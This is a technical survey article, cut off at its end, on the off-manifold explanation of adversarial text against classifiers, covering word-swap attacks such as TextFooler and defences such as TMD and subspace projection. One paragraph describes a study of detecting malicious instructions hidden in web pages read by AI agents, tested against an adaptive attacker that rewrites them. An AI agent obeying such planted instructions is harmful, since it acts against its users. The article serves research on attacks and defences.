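# Off-manifold explanations of adversarial text and the difficulty of rejecting it

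## Natural text, adversarial text and the space of possible inputs

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into fixed categories, such as positive and negative reviews or news topics. Engineers train a model on many texts whose correct labels they know, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match those labels. Adversarial text is text that someone has altered or built by automated search to make the classifier give a wrong label. The off-manifold conjecture is one explanation for why such text exists. It starts from the fact that the texts people write are a tiny part of all possible texts. It proposes that adversarial texts tend to fall outside that part, where the classifier has not been trained, and that the classifier labels them anyway because it has no way to reject an input.

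The off-manifold conjecture was first proposed for images. *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Nguyen and Luu, 2022) traces it to a 2016 paper by Tanay and Griffin and applies it to text, where several of its terms change meaning.

### From words to labels

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. In Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, each list has 4,096 numbers. Later layers mix these lists so that the numbers at each position depend on the surrounding words, and a final layer turns the result into one score per label. The label with the highest score is the output. *Machine Learning Basics*, a chapter from a 2015 draft of the textbook *Deep Learning*, writes classification as a function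 $f: \mathbb{R}^n \to \{1, \dots, k\}$ from a list of $n$ numbers to one of $k$ categories. The decision boundary is the surface where the output changes from one label to another.

An adversarial example is an input that a search has pushed across that boundary although its correct label has stayed the same. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, give one from a collection of movie reviews. A small recurrent network labelled this sentence negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." With "engineered circumstances" for "contrived situations" and "fully" for "totally", the same network labelled it positive. Their formal definition has two conditions. For a model $F$ and an original text $X$, the altered text $X_{\text{adv}}$ must satisfy

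$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon,$$

where Sim scores how alike the two texts are in meaning and grammar, and $\epsilon$ is the lowest score the attacker accepts.

TextFooler attacks a text classifier using only the model's outputs. It deletes each word in turn to find which ones change the score most, then looks up near-synonyms for those words. It drops candidates that have the wrong part of speech or change the meaning of the sentence too much. If a remaining candidate flips the label, the program stops; otherwise it keeps the one that most lowers the score of the correct label and moves on to the next word. Against BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, this cut accuracy on movie reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about one word in six. When the program chose which words to replace at random but otherwise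 worked the same way, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Most of the damage therefore comes from choosing which words to replace, and a classifier that handles rewording fairly well can still fail badly when a program searches for the changes that mislead it.

Human readers barely noticed the changes in a sample of attacked movie reviews. Their labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time, and they rated the grammar of the altered sentences 4.01 out of 5, against 4.22 for the originals. Attacks of this kind still work on standard classifiers. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, used a genetic algorithm to choose word replacements. In the best case this reduced accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, but it changed nearly twice as many words as two older attacks.

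### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold is a space that looks flat from close up. The surface of the Earth is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space, since latitude and longitude are enough to fix any point on it. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels is a point with 196,608 coordinates, and natural photographs occupy a tiny fraction of that space, as *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out. In the talk *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, Narayanan attributes this to constraints that leave the process generating the data few degrees of freedom. For example, a face can turn, smile or move into shadow, but its pixels cannot vary independently.

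*The Manifold Perspective on Auto-Encoders*, a chapter from an earlier draft of the same textbook, separates the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that nearly all the probability is concentrated in a tiny part of the space. In the chapter's example, the chance of getting a meaningful paragraph by picking each character independently is "exponentially tiny". The second is that probable inputs have probable neighbours. For example, a natural photograph shifted a tenth of a pixel to the left is still a natural photograph. The number of independent small changes of this sort is the manifold's local dimension, also called its intrinsic dimension.

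Schulte and Rügamer (2026) acknowledge in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that how well real data fit the manifold picture is debated. They also describe a looser version in which the data lie on several disconnected manifolds, roughly one per class, that may differ in dimension. Image collections provide evidence for this version.

### The argument in four premises

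Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, a system for defending image classifiers, used the hypothesis to explain why adversarial examples succeed. Put for text, the argument runs:

1. The natural processes behind a task, such as people writing reviews, produce only a tiny part of all possible strings.
2. Training constrains the classifier only on that part.
3. A search for errors can go outside it.
4. The classifier still gives a label to whatever the search finds.

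So adversarial texts will tend to lie off the natural part, and the labels they receive there will be unreliable.

The second premise follows from how training works. Training lowers an average error, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$, over $N$ collected texts $x_i$ with their correct labels $y_i$. A string that nobody ever writes adds nothing to this sum, so two classifiers that agree on every natural text and disagree on everything else have the same training error. The word "only" in the premise is a little strong, though, because the network's design and nearby training texts still shape its output on strings outside the training set, which is how it can label new reviews. Its labels outside the natural part are therefore not arbitrary, even though training doesn't check them.

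A standard classifier gives every input one of its fixed labels. This property, which appears in the fourth premise, is called forced choice. It applies even when no label in the set is appropriate for the input. *Designing Adversarially Resilient Classifiers using Resilient Feature Engineering* (2018) calls such an input a nonsense input.

Meng and Chen distinguish two ways a classifier can go wrong. In the first, the input lies far from the manifold, like a picture with no digit given to a digit classifier. No label is correct, but the classifier cannot reject the input. In the second, the input lies close to the manifold and has a correct label, but the classifier extrapolates badly. The altered movie review looks like the second case, since a human reader would still call it negative.

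The premises establish that a search *can* leave natural text, but the argument concludes that it tends to. A search might instead find more errors within natural text, since BERT mislabelled 14% of the ordinary movie reviews before anyone attacked it. Meng and Chen avoid this problem by counting an input as adversarial only if the classifier gets it wrong *and* it lies outside the set of naturally occurring inputs. They do this to keep ordinary test errors out of the count, which is reasonable for people building a defence, but it makes the off-manifold conjecture true by definition. Testing the conjecture requires a definition like that of Jin and colleagues, which leaves open where the altered text lies.

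### An illustrative count

A rough calculation shows how small the natural part is. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and strings of 20 tokens. There are $50{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{94}$, such strings. To estimate how many of them resemble ordinary text, one can use perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. A perplexity of 20 per token means that predicting the next token is, on average, as hard as guessing among 20 equally likely ones. That gives about $20^{20}$, or $10^{26}$, typical strings, and their share of the total is

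$$\frac{20^{20}}{50{,}000^{20}} \approx 10^{-68}.$$

The inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration, and the result hardly depends on them. A perplexity of 100 would give a share of $10^{-54}$. Length matters more, since the share drops to about $10^{-340}$ at 100 tokens and a perplexity of 20.

The calculation also implies that every particular sentence is improbable. A typical string of 20 tokens has a probability of around $10^{-26}$. Meng and Chen count an input as natural if the process generates it with non-negligible probability, so their test does not work for text without modification. A string's probability is informative only when compared with the probabilities of other strings of the same length.

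The count strongly supports the first premise but gives much weaker support to the conclusion, because attackers seldom pick strings at random. Suppose an attacker may change any three words of a 20-word review and has 50 candidates for each, the most that TextFooler considers. That makes $1{,}140 \times 50^3$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{8}$, altered reviews. If each word is treated as one token, all of these could be among the $10^{26}$ typical strings, and counting alone does not establish whether they are. If the attacker replaces all twenty words, the number of altered reviews rises to about $10^{34}$, which exceeds the number of typical strings, so nearly all of them must be atypical. The counting argument is stronger when the attacker has more freedom, and weakest for the light edits that human readers overlook.

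### Why text is not like an image

An attacker who works on an image can add a little to every pixel and make the addition as small as necessary. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest attacks, computes

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \text{Loss}(x, l_x)),$$

where $l_x$ is the correct label of image $x$: it moves each pixel by the amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. Text has no equivalent of a shrinking $\epsilon$. No word lies halfway between "contrived" and "engineered", and the smallest edit to a string of tokens swaps, adds or removes a whole token. An attacker on text therefore aims to preserve the meaning, since hiding the change itself is out of the question.

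Text is discrete, which also makes "manifold" a poor description of it. Dimension describes how the amount of data inside a small ball grows with the ball's radius. Doubling the radius doubles the amount along a line and quadruples it on a surface. A small enough ball around an isolated point contains only that point, even if the radius changes slightly, so the dimension is zero. Schulte and Rügamer apply this to language models. A finite set of token sequences is a set of isolated points, and each layer of the network maps it to another such set, so the intrinsic dimension is zero throughout. Natural strings therefore do not literally form a manifold. The idea of concentration still holds, since *The Manifold Perspective on Auto-Encoders* notes that it applies equally well to discrete data.

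In practice, researchers who report a text's distance from "the manifold" have fitted a smooth surface to a cloud of points, and the distance depends partly on the fit. Images raise this difficulty too. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) calls it incredibly hard to decide whether a natural image is on or off the manifold, and adds that "out-of-distribution" applies poorly to an individual image.

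### Three places to measure distance

The most direct measure of how far a text lies from natural text is the probability a language model assigns to it. This can be expressed as perplexity, which is high when the text is unusual. Attackers can use the same measure. Singh and colleagues describe an early genetic attack, by Alzantot and colleagues, that used a language model to reject replacement words that did not fit the context.

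Distance between token or word embeddings is a different quantity. TextFooler picks replacements whose embeddings are close to the original word's, so this distance compares the new text with the old one and is little guide to how the new text compares with natural text in general. Each token in the altered review is an ordinary vocabulary item that also appears in natural texts, with the same embedding, so if anything is unusual, it is the combination of tokens.

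The token embeddings also do not form a smooth surface that a text could leave. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, counted how many tokens fall within a given radius of each token. On a manifold that does not bend too sharply, the logarithm of this count should rise linearly with the logarithm of the radius, and the slope should equal the manifold's dimension. In all four models they tested (GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B), the slope changed around some tokens by more than chance would explain. Many of these tokens were word fragments or could appear only at the start of a word.

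The remaining place to look for a manifold is the model's internal representation of the whole text, the vector it computes after mixing all the tokens together. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the negative result for raw token embeddings but reports that the later, contextual representations do lie on a low-dimensional manifold. It bases this on estimates of intrinsic dimension, which are shaky evidence. Schulte and Rügamer proved that the true dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next in networks whose layers stretch distances by no more than a bounded factor, which covers most designs in use. Yet the common estimators show it increasing through the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, so they must be measuring something other than the true dimension. A fitted surface can still help separate attacked texts from natural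 ones, even if the natural ones do not truly form a manifold.

A text can be close to natural text in one of these places and far from it in another. Nguyen and Luu found that attacked movie reviews lay far from natural reviews in the internal representation, even though the attack chose replacement words that BERT predicted would fit the context. When they instead replaced the same share of words with randomly chosen synonyms, the reviews stayed close. TextFooler once replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other." The two verbs are close as word embeddings, but hardly anyone would write the resulting sentence. A genuine review can also have a very high perplexity if it is full of misspellings and foreign names.

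## Synonym swaps in reviews and news stories: measuring and undoing the distance

Nguyen and Luu made the first direct test of the off-manifold conjecture on text. They fitted a surface to a language model's internal representations of ordinary reviews and news stories, then measured how far attacked texts lay from it. They also used the surface in a defence, Textual Manifold-based Defense (TMD), which moves each input's representation to a nearby point on the surface before the classifier labels it.

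### Three attacks that swap words

Nguyen and Luu used three word-substitution attacks: TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack. The other two follow the same outline as TextFooler, ranking the words by importance and then trying replacements in that order until the label changes or the attack reaches a limit. In TextFooler's basic score, the importance of a word is the fall in the correct label's score when the attacker deletes it:

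$$I_i = f_y(x) - f_y(x_{-i}),$$

where $f_y$ is the model's score for the correct label $y$, and $x_{-i}$ is the text $x$ without its $i$-th word.

The three attacks differ mainly in where the replacements come from. TextFooler uses words with similar embeddings. BERT-Attack uses words that BERT predicts for that position, which fit the context but need not be synonyms. PWWS uses synonyms, and its ranking also accounts for how much the best synonym lowers the probability of the correct label. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) gives an example in which PWWS changes "E-mail scam targets police chief" to "E-mail scam targets police headman".

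Nguyen and Luu took their limits on the attacker from a benchmark of defences, *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021). The attacker may change at most 10% of the words in film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp, and at most 30% in AG News, which contains short news items on four topics. Each word has at most 50 possible replacements, and the similarity between the old and new texts, as measured by a separate model, must be at least 0.84. The attacker can therefore change about 31 words in an average IMDB review of 314 words, and about 16 in an average news item of 53 words.

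### Fitting a surface to the embeddings

TMD works on a single embedding for the whole text. BERT produces a vector of 768 numbers at a special position at the start of its input, and the final layer normally classifies this vector. Nguyen and Luu trained BERT on the classification task, then collected these vectors for the training texts.

To model where the vectors lie, they used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers $z$ into an artificial embedding, and the discriminator estimates whether an embedding came from a real text. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more realistic embeddings. The fitted surface is the set of embeddings that the trained generator can produce.

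Earlier studies had found that contextual embeddings form separate clusters, which an ordinary GAN has trouble modeling. It draws $z$ from a normal distribution, which covers a connected space, and its generator is continuous, so its outputs form a connected set. That set can reach every cluster only by also including points in the gaps between them.

Nguyen and Luu therefore used an InfoGAN, which gives the generator a second input: a discrete code $c$ with $K$ possible values. Each value can produce its own piece of the surface. A third network, $Q$, guesses the code from the embedding, and training rewards correct guesses so that different codes come to produce different pieces. The training objective is

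$$\min_{G,Q}\max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{t}[\log D(t)] + \mathbb{E}_{z,c}[\log(1-D(G(z,c)))] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z,c}[\log Q(c \mid G(z,c))],$$

where $t$ is a real embedding, $G$ the generator, $D$ the discriminator and $\lambda$ the weight on guessing the code. Nobody knows the right number of pieces in advance, so the method also learns how often each code should occur, and superfluous codes drop out. For BERT on IMDB, $z$ and $c$ together have 90 numbers, far fewer than the 768 in an embedding.

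When a new text arrives, TMD computes its embedding $t$ and lets $Q$ choose a code $c_t$. It then draws $k$ random values of $z$, generates an embedding from each and keeps the value $z^*$ whose embedding is nearest to $t$:

$$\hat t = G(z^*, c_t), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{z_1,\dots,z_k} \lVert G(z_i, c_t) - t \rVert.$$

The classifier labels $\hat t$ instead of $t$. The distance $\lVert t - \hat t \rVert$ measures how far the text is from the surface.

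Searching more thoroughly for the nearest point made the defence worse. Drawing too many samples lowered accuracy under attack. When the samples were refined by gradient descent, accuracy under BERT-Attack on IMDB was between 26.5% and 33.1%, depending on the step size, compared with 33.7% without refinement. Nguyen and Luu suspect that a thorough search finds values of $z$ that the generator rarely received in training, and that these produce unnatural embeddings. If so, TMD depends on staying where natural embeddings are dense, not just close to the surface.

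### Where the attacked reviews landed

Using this distance, Nguyen and Luu found that attacked reviews move away from natural ones, while randomly altered reviews stay close. They took reviews from the IMDB test set, attacked them with BERT-Attack, and saw the same pattern in BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and XLNet. In all three, the distances of the original and randomly altered reviews were distributed almost identically.

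The generator had not seen the test reviews, so memorisation does not explain why the originals were close to the surface. Replacing words also does not by itself push a review off the surface.

But the attacked reviews also differ from the randomly altered ones in that the attack kept going until the label changed. A model trained to separate positive from negative reviews places their embeddings in different regions, with few natural reviews in between. An attack that stops as soon as the label flips usually leaves the review in this sparse area, just across the decision boundary. A review there is far from the fitted surface even if its wording is ordinary, and an unaltered lukewarm review might land in the same place.

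Work on detection supports this concern. *ADDMU* (2022) suggests that ordinary text attacks mostly produce inputs near the decision boundary, where the two most likely labels have similar probabilities. When the attack instead continued until the model was confident in the wrong label, two leading detectors did worse than random guessing, because they had been detecting closeness to the boundary. But not every attack leaves its result near the boundary. In an image experiment, *The Odds are Odd* (2019) found that natural images were slightly closer to the boundary than adversarial ones, at average distances of 0.27 and 0.37. The distance for text therefore has to be measured.

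The experiment lacks a control group of natural reviews that BERT misclassifies without any attack. BERT was 92.15% accurate on IMDB, so it misclassified about 1,960 of the 25,000 test reviews. The conjecture would have much better support if these reviews lay close to the surface. If they were as far from it as the attacked reviews, distance would be a sign of difficult or borderline inputs. The fairest comparison would match natural and attacked reviews on BERT's confidence, because some natural errors probably lie deep inside the wrong cluster.

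The random replacements are also an imperfect match for the attack, because they were synonyms, whereas BERT-Attack uses words that BERT predicts for the context. Choosing at random from BERT-Attack's own candidates would show whether the distance comes from the search or from the list of candidates.

### Undoing the distance

If a model misclassifies attacked texts because their embeddings have left the surface, moving them back should restore many of the correct labels. The table shows BERT's accuracy under attack in per cent, alongside the best of three rival defences. Two of the rivals, ASCC and DNE, train the model on mixtures of synonym embeddings. The third, SAFER, classifies many randomly reworded copies of the input and combines the results.

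| Texts | Attack | No defence | Best rival | TMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | PWWS | 39.2 | 39.3 (SAFER) | 70.0 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 27.9 | 35.5 (SAFER) | 50.0 |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 39.0 | 52.3 (DNE) | 55.2 |
| IMDB | PWWS | 6.5 | 41.4 (SAFER) | 38.7 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 2.3 | 39.1 (SAFER) | 44.2 |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 1.0 | 30.7 (SAFER) | 33.7 |
| Yelp | PWWS | 13.7 | 33.3 (DNE) | 36.8 |
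| Yelp | TextFooler | 10.5 | 31.2 (DNE) | 40.9 |
| Yelp | BERT-Attack | 2.8 | 43.8 (DNE) | 28.6 |

TMD barely changed accuracy without an attack, which was 92.17% on IMDB. Across three models and three datasets, it came first in 23 of 27 comparisons. Two of its four losses are in the table. The other two were for XLNet on IMDB, where DNE reached 42.9% against TMD's 25.3% under PWWS, and 26.6% against 21.3% under BERT-Attack. Each figure comes from 1,000 test texts, so chance alone can move it by about three points, and some of the narrower wins and losses are weak evidence of a real difference.

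The gains over no defence are far too large to be chance, but more than half of the IMDB reviews still ended up with the wrong label when BERT was combined with TMD. In those cases, the attack's word swaps caused an error even after projection. A larger model did not always help. On AG News, TMD raised the larger BERT's accuracy under TextFooler only from 20.8% to 30.5%, and its accuracy without an attack fell from 94.6% to 92.8%.

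Nguyen and Luu also replaced the InfoGAN with a similar generator that had no discrete code, so its surface was connected, with no gaps between clusters. With this change, BERT's accuracy under BERT-Attack on IMDB fell from 33.7% to 4.3%, and RoBERTa's fell from 51.6% to 2.9%. BERT's accuracy on unattacked reviews stayed at about 92%, so the connected surface still preserved the information the classifier needed.

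Nguyen and Luu conclude that a good fit requires separate pieces. The result also fits the decision-boundary explanation. A connected surface can pass through the gap between the clusters, so an attacked review in the gap stays roughly where it is, while the InfoGAN has to move it into one cluster or another. If this explanation is right, most of TMD's benefit comes from undoing a move into the gap, which any attack that stops at the first label change would produce.

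### Reruns and attacks aimed at the defence

Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, retested TMD and got similar results. With TMD, BERT's accuracy on IMDB was 45.1% under TextFooler and 36.2% under BERT-Attack. Their undefended model started higher, at 11.9% and 8.9%, so the improvement was a little smaller. The ranking also changed, with SAFER ahead of TMD at 50.5% and 43.1%. With RoBERTa on IMDB, TMD remained the best defence.

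Their own defence, AdvFooler, adds random noise to the classifier's internal representations and uses no model of natural text. The noise makes the scores vary from one query to the next, which spoils the attacker's ranking of the words. AdvFooler reached 49.1% under TextFooler and 40.7% under BERT-Attack, also ahead of TMD. The ranking matters a lot to the attack. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, TextFooler did far less damage when it chose words at random. A defence can therefore raise accuracy under attack by hindering the search, even if most of the misleading texts still exist and a better search could find them.

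Some evidence suggests that TMD does this as well. On AG News, TMD had nearly the same accuracy under TextFooler (51.6%) as FreeLB (49.9%), a training method that adds no randomness when the model is in use. But the attack needed an average of 745 queries against TMD and 701 against AdvFooler, compared with only 357 against FreeLB. TMD draws random samples of $z$, so its scores also vary between queries unless the defender fixes the samples in advance.

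Randomness cannot be the whole explanation, because the version with a connected surface also used random samples and gave almost no protection. The discrete code may also hinder the attacker's search. As long as $Q$ chooses the same code, the projected embedding stays in the same piece of the surface, and changing one word may barely affect the score. The attacker would then have little to guide it until the embedding jumps to another piece.

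An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, could separate these explanations. The attacks on TMD queried the protected model and saw its scores, but neither Nguyen and Luu nor Hoang and colleagues designed any of them to exploit the projection. An adaptive attack could average the scores from repeated queries. Hoang and colleagues expect this to recover roughly the original ranking of words against AdvFooler, though they did not try it. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) reports that averaging helped attackers only slightly against a defence that swaps in random synonyms.

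A more direct option is to keep changing words after the label flips, as *ADDMU* did, until the embedding lies well inside the wrong cluster, where projection would leave it. *ADDMU* reports that continuing the attack did not reduce the quality of the text much. If TMD failed this test, its success against standard attacks would reflect where those attacks stop more than where misleading texts can lie.

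Attacks on projection defences for images give reason to expect similar trouble with text. MagNet and PixelDefend, both from 2017, and Defense-GAN, from 2018, used models of natural images to move an input towards the data before classifying it. Defense-GAN worked much like TMD, using gradient descent to find the generated image closest to the input. Carlini and Wagner soon got past MagNet, and in 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got past PixelDefend and, in part, Defense-GAN. They also found that Defense-GAN's generator could itself produce images that looked like the originals but were misclassified. Errors of this kind limit any projection defence, because the images already lie on the surface it projects onto and even a perfect projection would leave them unchanged.

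### Simpler projections, and one that removes the main direction

Later defences for text used simpler surfaces. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Subspace Defense*, replaced the generator with a flat subspace. They collected BERT's vectors for natural sentences from film reviews and found the $p$ directions in which these vectors vary most. They then removed everything outside those directions:

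$$\hat h_p = V_p V_p^{T} h,$$

where $h$ is the vector for an input and the columns of $V_p$ are the chosen directions. This improved accuracy under TextFooler without much loss on natural sentences. Projecting onto the main directions of the attacked sentences did not help.

This is better evidence for the conjecture than distance alone, because if projection restores the correct label, the part of the vector outside the main natural directions must have contributed to the error. A flat subspace is connected and contains the line between any two of its points, so projection would not move an input halfway between the positive and negative clusters. The success of a connected subspace here also seems at odds with the failure of Nguyen and Luu's connected generator, though the two methods differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

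Zheng and colleagues then built the projection into the model and trained the two together. They also used adversarial training and a term that keeps the retained and discarded parts independent. On IMDB, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 5.3% to 78.6%. It was 34.7% without the projection and 45.5% without adversarial training, so both contributed. Five to ten dimensions worked best. On recognising duplicate questions, however, a rival defence reached 47.2%, compared with 34.1% for this method. All of these attacks were standard ones.

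Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, did nearly the reverse, which also helped. For each text, they found the direction that accounts for most of the variation in its token vectors and removed it. With BERT on SST-2, a collection of short film-review sentences, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 6.3% to 30.4%. They attribute the gain to embeddings being spread more evenly in all directions, which leaves the attacker fewer weak spots.

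The two results are compatible because one method concerns variation across texts and the other concerns variation among the tokens of a single text. But Wang and colleagues removed a dominant feature of natural inputs and still made the classifier harder to attack. Better accuracy against standard attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works by returning inputs to the data manifold. Their method helped less with Qwen2.5, a newer language model. After ordinary training for the task, Qwen2.5 classified 93.5% of sentences correctly, but only 5.7% under TextFooler. Removing one direction raised accuracy under attack to 9.1%, and removing three raised it to 13.2%.

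Other defences clean up the input without projecting an embedding. *ROIC-DM* (2024) classifies text with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise in steps. It scored 27.7 points higher on AG News under TextFooler than an earlier method that purifies the text before classification. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, ask a large language model to rewrite the input several times and average the classifier's outputs over the input and the rewrites. A language model's rewrite is likely to be ordinary text, so this resembles a projection done in words. They justify the method without a manifold, arguing that the attacker started from a text the classifier labelled correctly and the rewrites keep its meaning, so the classifier should label most of them correctly too.

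Detectors based on the same conjecture, such as the one in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025), flag off-manifold inputs instead of correcting them.

### Training on embeddings that no text produces

Adversarial training approaches the problem from the other side. Instead of moving an unusual input back to familiar territory, the engineer trains the classifier to give the right label in the unfamiliar territory nearby. In embedding space, this means solving

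$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(e,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(e+\delta),\, y\big) \Big],$$

where $e$ is the embedding of a training text, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ a small change to the embedding, $\ell$ the error and $\theta$ the classifier's internal numbers. The inner step finds the most damaging change of size at most $\epsilon$, usually by following the gradient. The outer step adjusts the classifier to withstand it. Unlike words, embeddings can change by any amount, so this avoids the difficulty that text has no small changes. The resulting vector $e+\delta$ need not be the embedding of any text.

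Miyato and colleagues brought this method to text in 2017, and FreeLB reduced the computation it needed in 2020. Both were mainly meant to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs, but the training also helps against attacks. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, a variant called FreeLB++ beat every other defence on IMDB by a wide margin. Nguyen and Luu adopted that benchmark's attack limits but did not compare their defence with FreeLB++, which weakens their claim to have outperformed previous defences. Hoang and colleagues compared TMD with the original FreeLB. With BERT under TextFooler, TMD was well ahead on IMDB, at 45.1% against 28.9%, but only slightly ahead on AG News.

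Results for this kind of training also vary widely between laboratories. On SST-2 under TextFooler, Zheng and colleagues report 29.4% for FreeLB, while Wang and colleagues report 10.8%, although their undefended models scored almost the same (6.1% and 6.3%). Comparisons between defences are therefore more trustworthy within one set of experiments than across several.

If training on impossible embeddings protects against real attacks, this supports one premise of the off-manifold argument, that ordinary training leaves the classifier poorly constrained outside the data. It doesn't show where the attacked texts lie, because the region around a natural embedding can also contain the embeddings of ordinary rewordings, and training on the whole region protects those too.

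*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested a classifier against a tougher attacker, one that could repeatedly rewrite its instructions using feedback from the protected AI agent. The classifier looks for instructions that an attacker has hidden in web pages or messages the agent reads. It examines each sentence's embedding and the change the sentence makes to the embedding of the user's request and the whole document. Liu and colleagues trained some versions on embeddings shifted in the most damaging direction, and others on paraphrases of the malicious instructions written by a language model.

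In one set of simulated tasks, this attacker succeeded in 52.5% of cases against an unprotected agent and in 8.0% against the classifier without adversarial training. Adversarial training could reduce that rate to zero with a modest drop in completed tasks, though in some other settings, such as work on GitHub, the drop was much larger and the benefit small. Testing against a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. None of the fixed attacks succeeded against PIGuard, an existing filter, but the success rate rose to 26.7% once the attacker could adapt.

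Training on paraphrases and training on shifted embeddings gave almost the same trade-off between security and completed tasks, with paraphrases slightly ahead. The shifted embeddings were therefore nearly as useful for training as the embeddings of real sentences, even though there may be no sentence that produces them.

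## Attacks that keep the text fluent

Adversarial texts that read like ordinary language challenge the off-manifold conjecture most directly. If a person could easily have written the text, the classifier cannot be getting it wrong because the text is unnatural. Some researchers have built attacks meant to produce only natural sentences, and others have asked people how natural the output of existing attacks looks.

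### Searching among the sentences a generator can produce

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, attacked classifiers with the kind of generator that TMD later used for defence. Their generator $G$ turns a list of numbers $z$ into a sentence. A second network, the inverter $I$, estimates which $z$ would produce a given sentence $x$. The attack looks for the closest $z$ whose sentence gets a different label from the classifier $f$:

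$$x^* = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \lVert \tilde z - I(x) \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x).$$

The program tries random points around $I(x)$, widens the range until some of them change the label, and keeps the nearest one that does. The generator produces every candidate, so the candidates are natural text to the extent that the generator has learned to produce it.

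Zhao and colleagues trained the generator on 570,000 pairs of sentences written by people. Each classifier labels the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither (neutral). In one pair, the first sentence was "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling" and the second was "The man is walking his dog", a contradiction. The weakest classifier changed its label to "follows" when the second sentence became "The man is walking by the dog." The strongest changed its label only when the second sentence became "A man is winning a race", which it labelled neutral.

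| Classifier | Test accuracy | Average distance in $z$ | Judged grammatical | Judged similar to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word embeddings | 62.0% | 0.12 | not tested | not tested |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 69.6% | 0.14 | 86% | 81% |
| TreeLSTM, which also uses the grammar | 89.0% | 0.26 | 78% | 58% |

The distances are averages over 1,260 test sentences, but the human judgements come from a pilot study with 20 sentence pairs and four responses per question.

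The formula requires the classifier's label to change but doesn't require the correct label to stay the same. Even a perfect classifier would have a nearest sentence with a different label, and the attack would return it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that large changes can alter the true class. The classifier does mislabel the sentence about the dog, since nothing about grilling implies it. But "neutral" is a defensible label for the sentence about the race, which may concern another man. The method therefore gives good evidence of errors on fluent text in weak classifiers and much less evidence of them in the strongest one.

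### Writing new text around influential words

*NaturalAdversaries* (Gabriel, Palangi and Choi, 2022) dropped the requirement that the new text resemble an old one. The method first finds the words that most influence the classifier's decision, using either its outputs alone (LIME) or its gradients. A small version of the language model GPT-2 then writes a new text from those words and the opposite label. For example, it might use words that the classifier associates with hate speech in a message that is not hateful.

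Gabriel and colleagues compared this with TextFooler and with HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose word swaps. For each method, three people judged each of 150 examples for naturalness and correct label. They did not use the second classifier in the table to create the examples.

| Task | Method | Judged natural | Fooled target | Fooled second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | TextFooler | 53% | 69% | 59% |
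| Hate speech | HotFlip | 27% | 30% | 55% |
| Hate speech | NaturalAdversaries, LIME | 67% | 30% | 55% |
| Hate speech | NaturalAdversaries, gradients | 73% | 21% | 36% |
| Sentence pairs | TextFooler | 57% | 57% | 46% |
| Sentence pairs | HotFlip | 64% | 33% | 38% |
| Sentence pairs | NaturalAdversaries, LIME | 73% | 31% | 43% |
| Sentence pairs | NaturalAdversaries, gradients | 89% | 27% | 42% |

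GPT-2's more natural texts fooled the target only about a third to a half as often as TextFooler's. But TextFooler keeps querying the target until the label flips, while GPT-2 generates text without querying it. TextFooler loses this advantage against the second classifier, and the gap nearly closes in three of the four comparisons. Much of the gap on the original target is therefore due to GPT-2's lack of feedback rather than the naturalness of its text.

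The starting texts came from DynaHate and ANLI, two collections that people wrote to fool classifiers. Gabriel and colleagues excluded texts that were already adversarial, so that the success rates would reflect only the changes each method made. The excluded texts are in one way better evidence against the conjecture than any text GPT-2 generated, because they are entirely human-written.

### What readers notice

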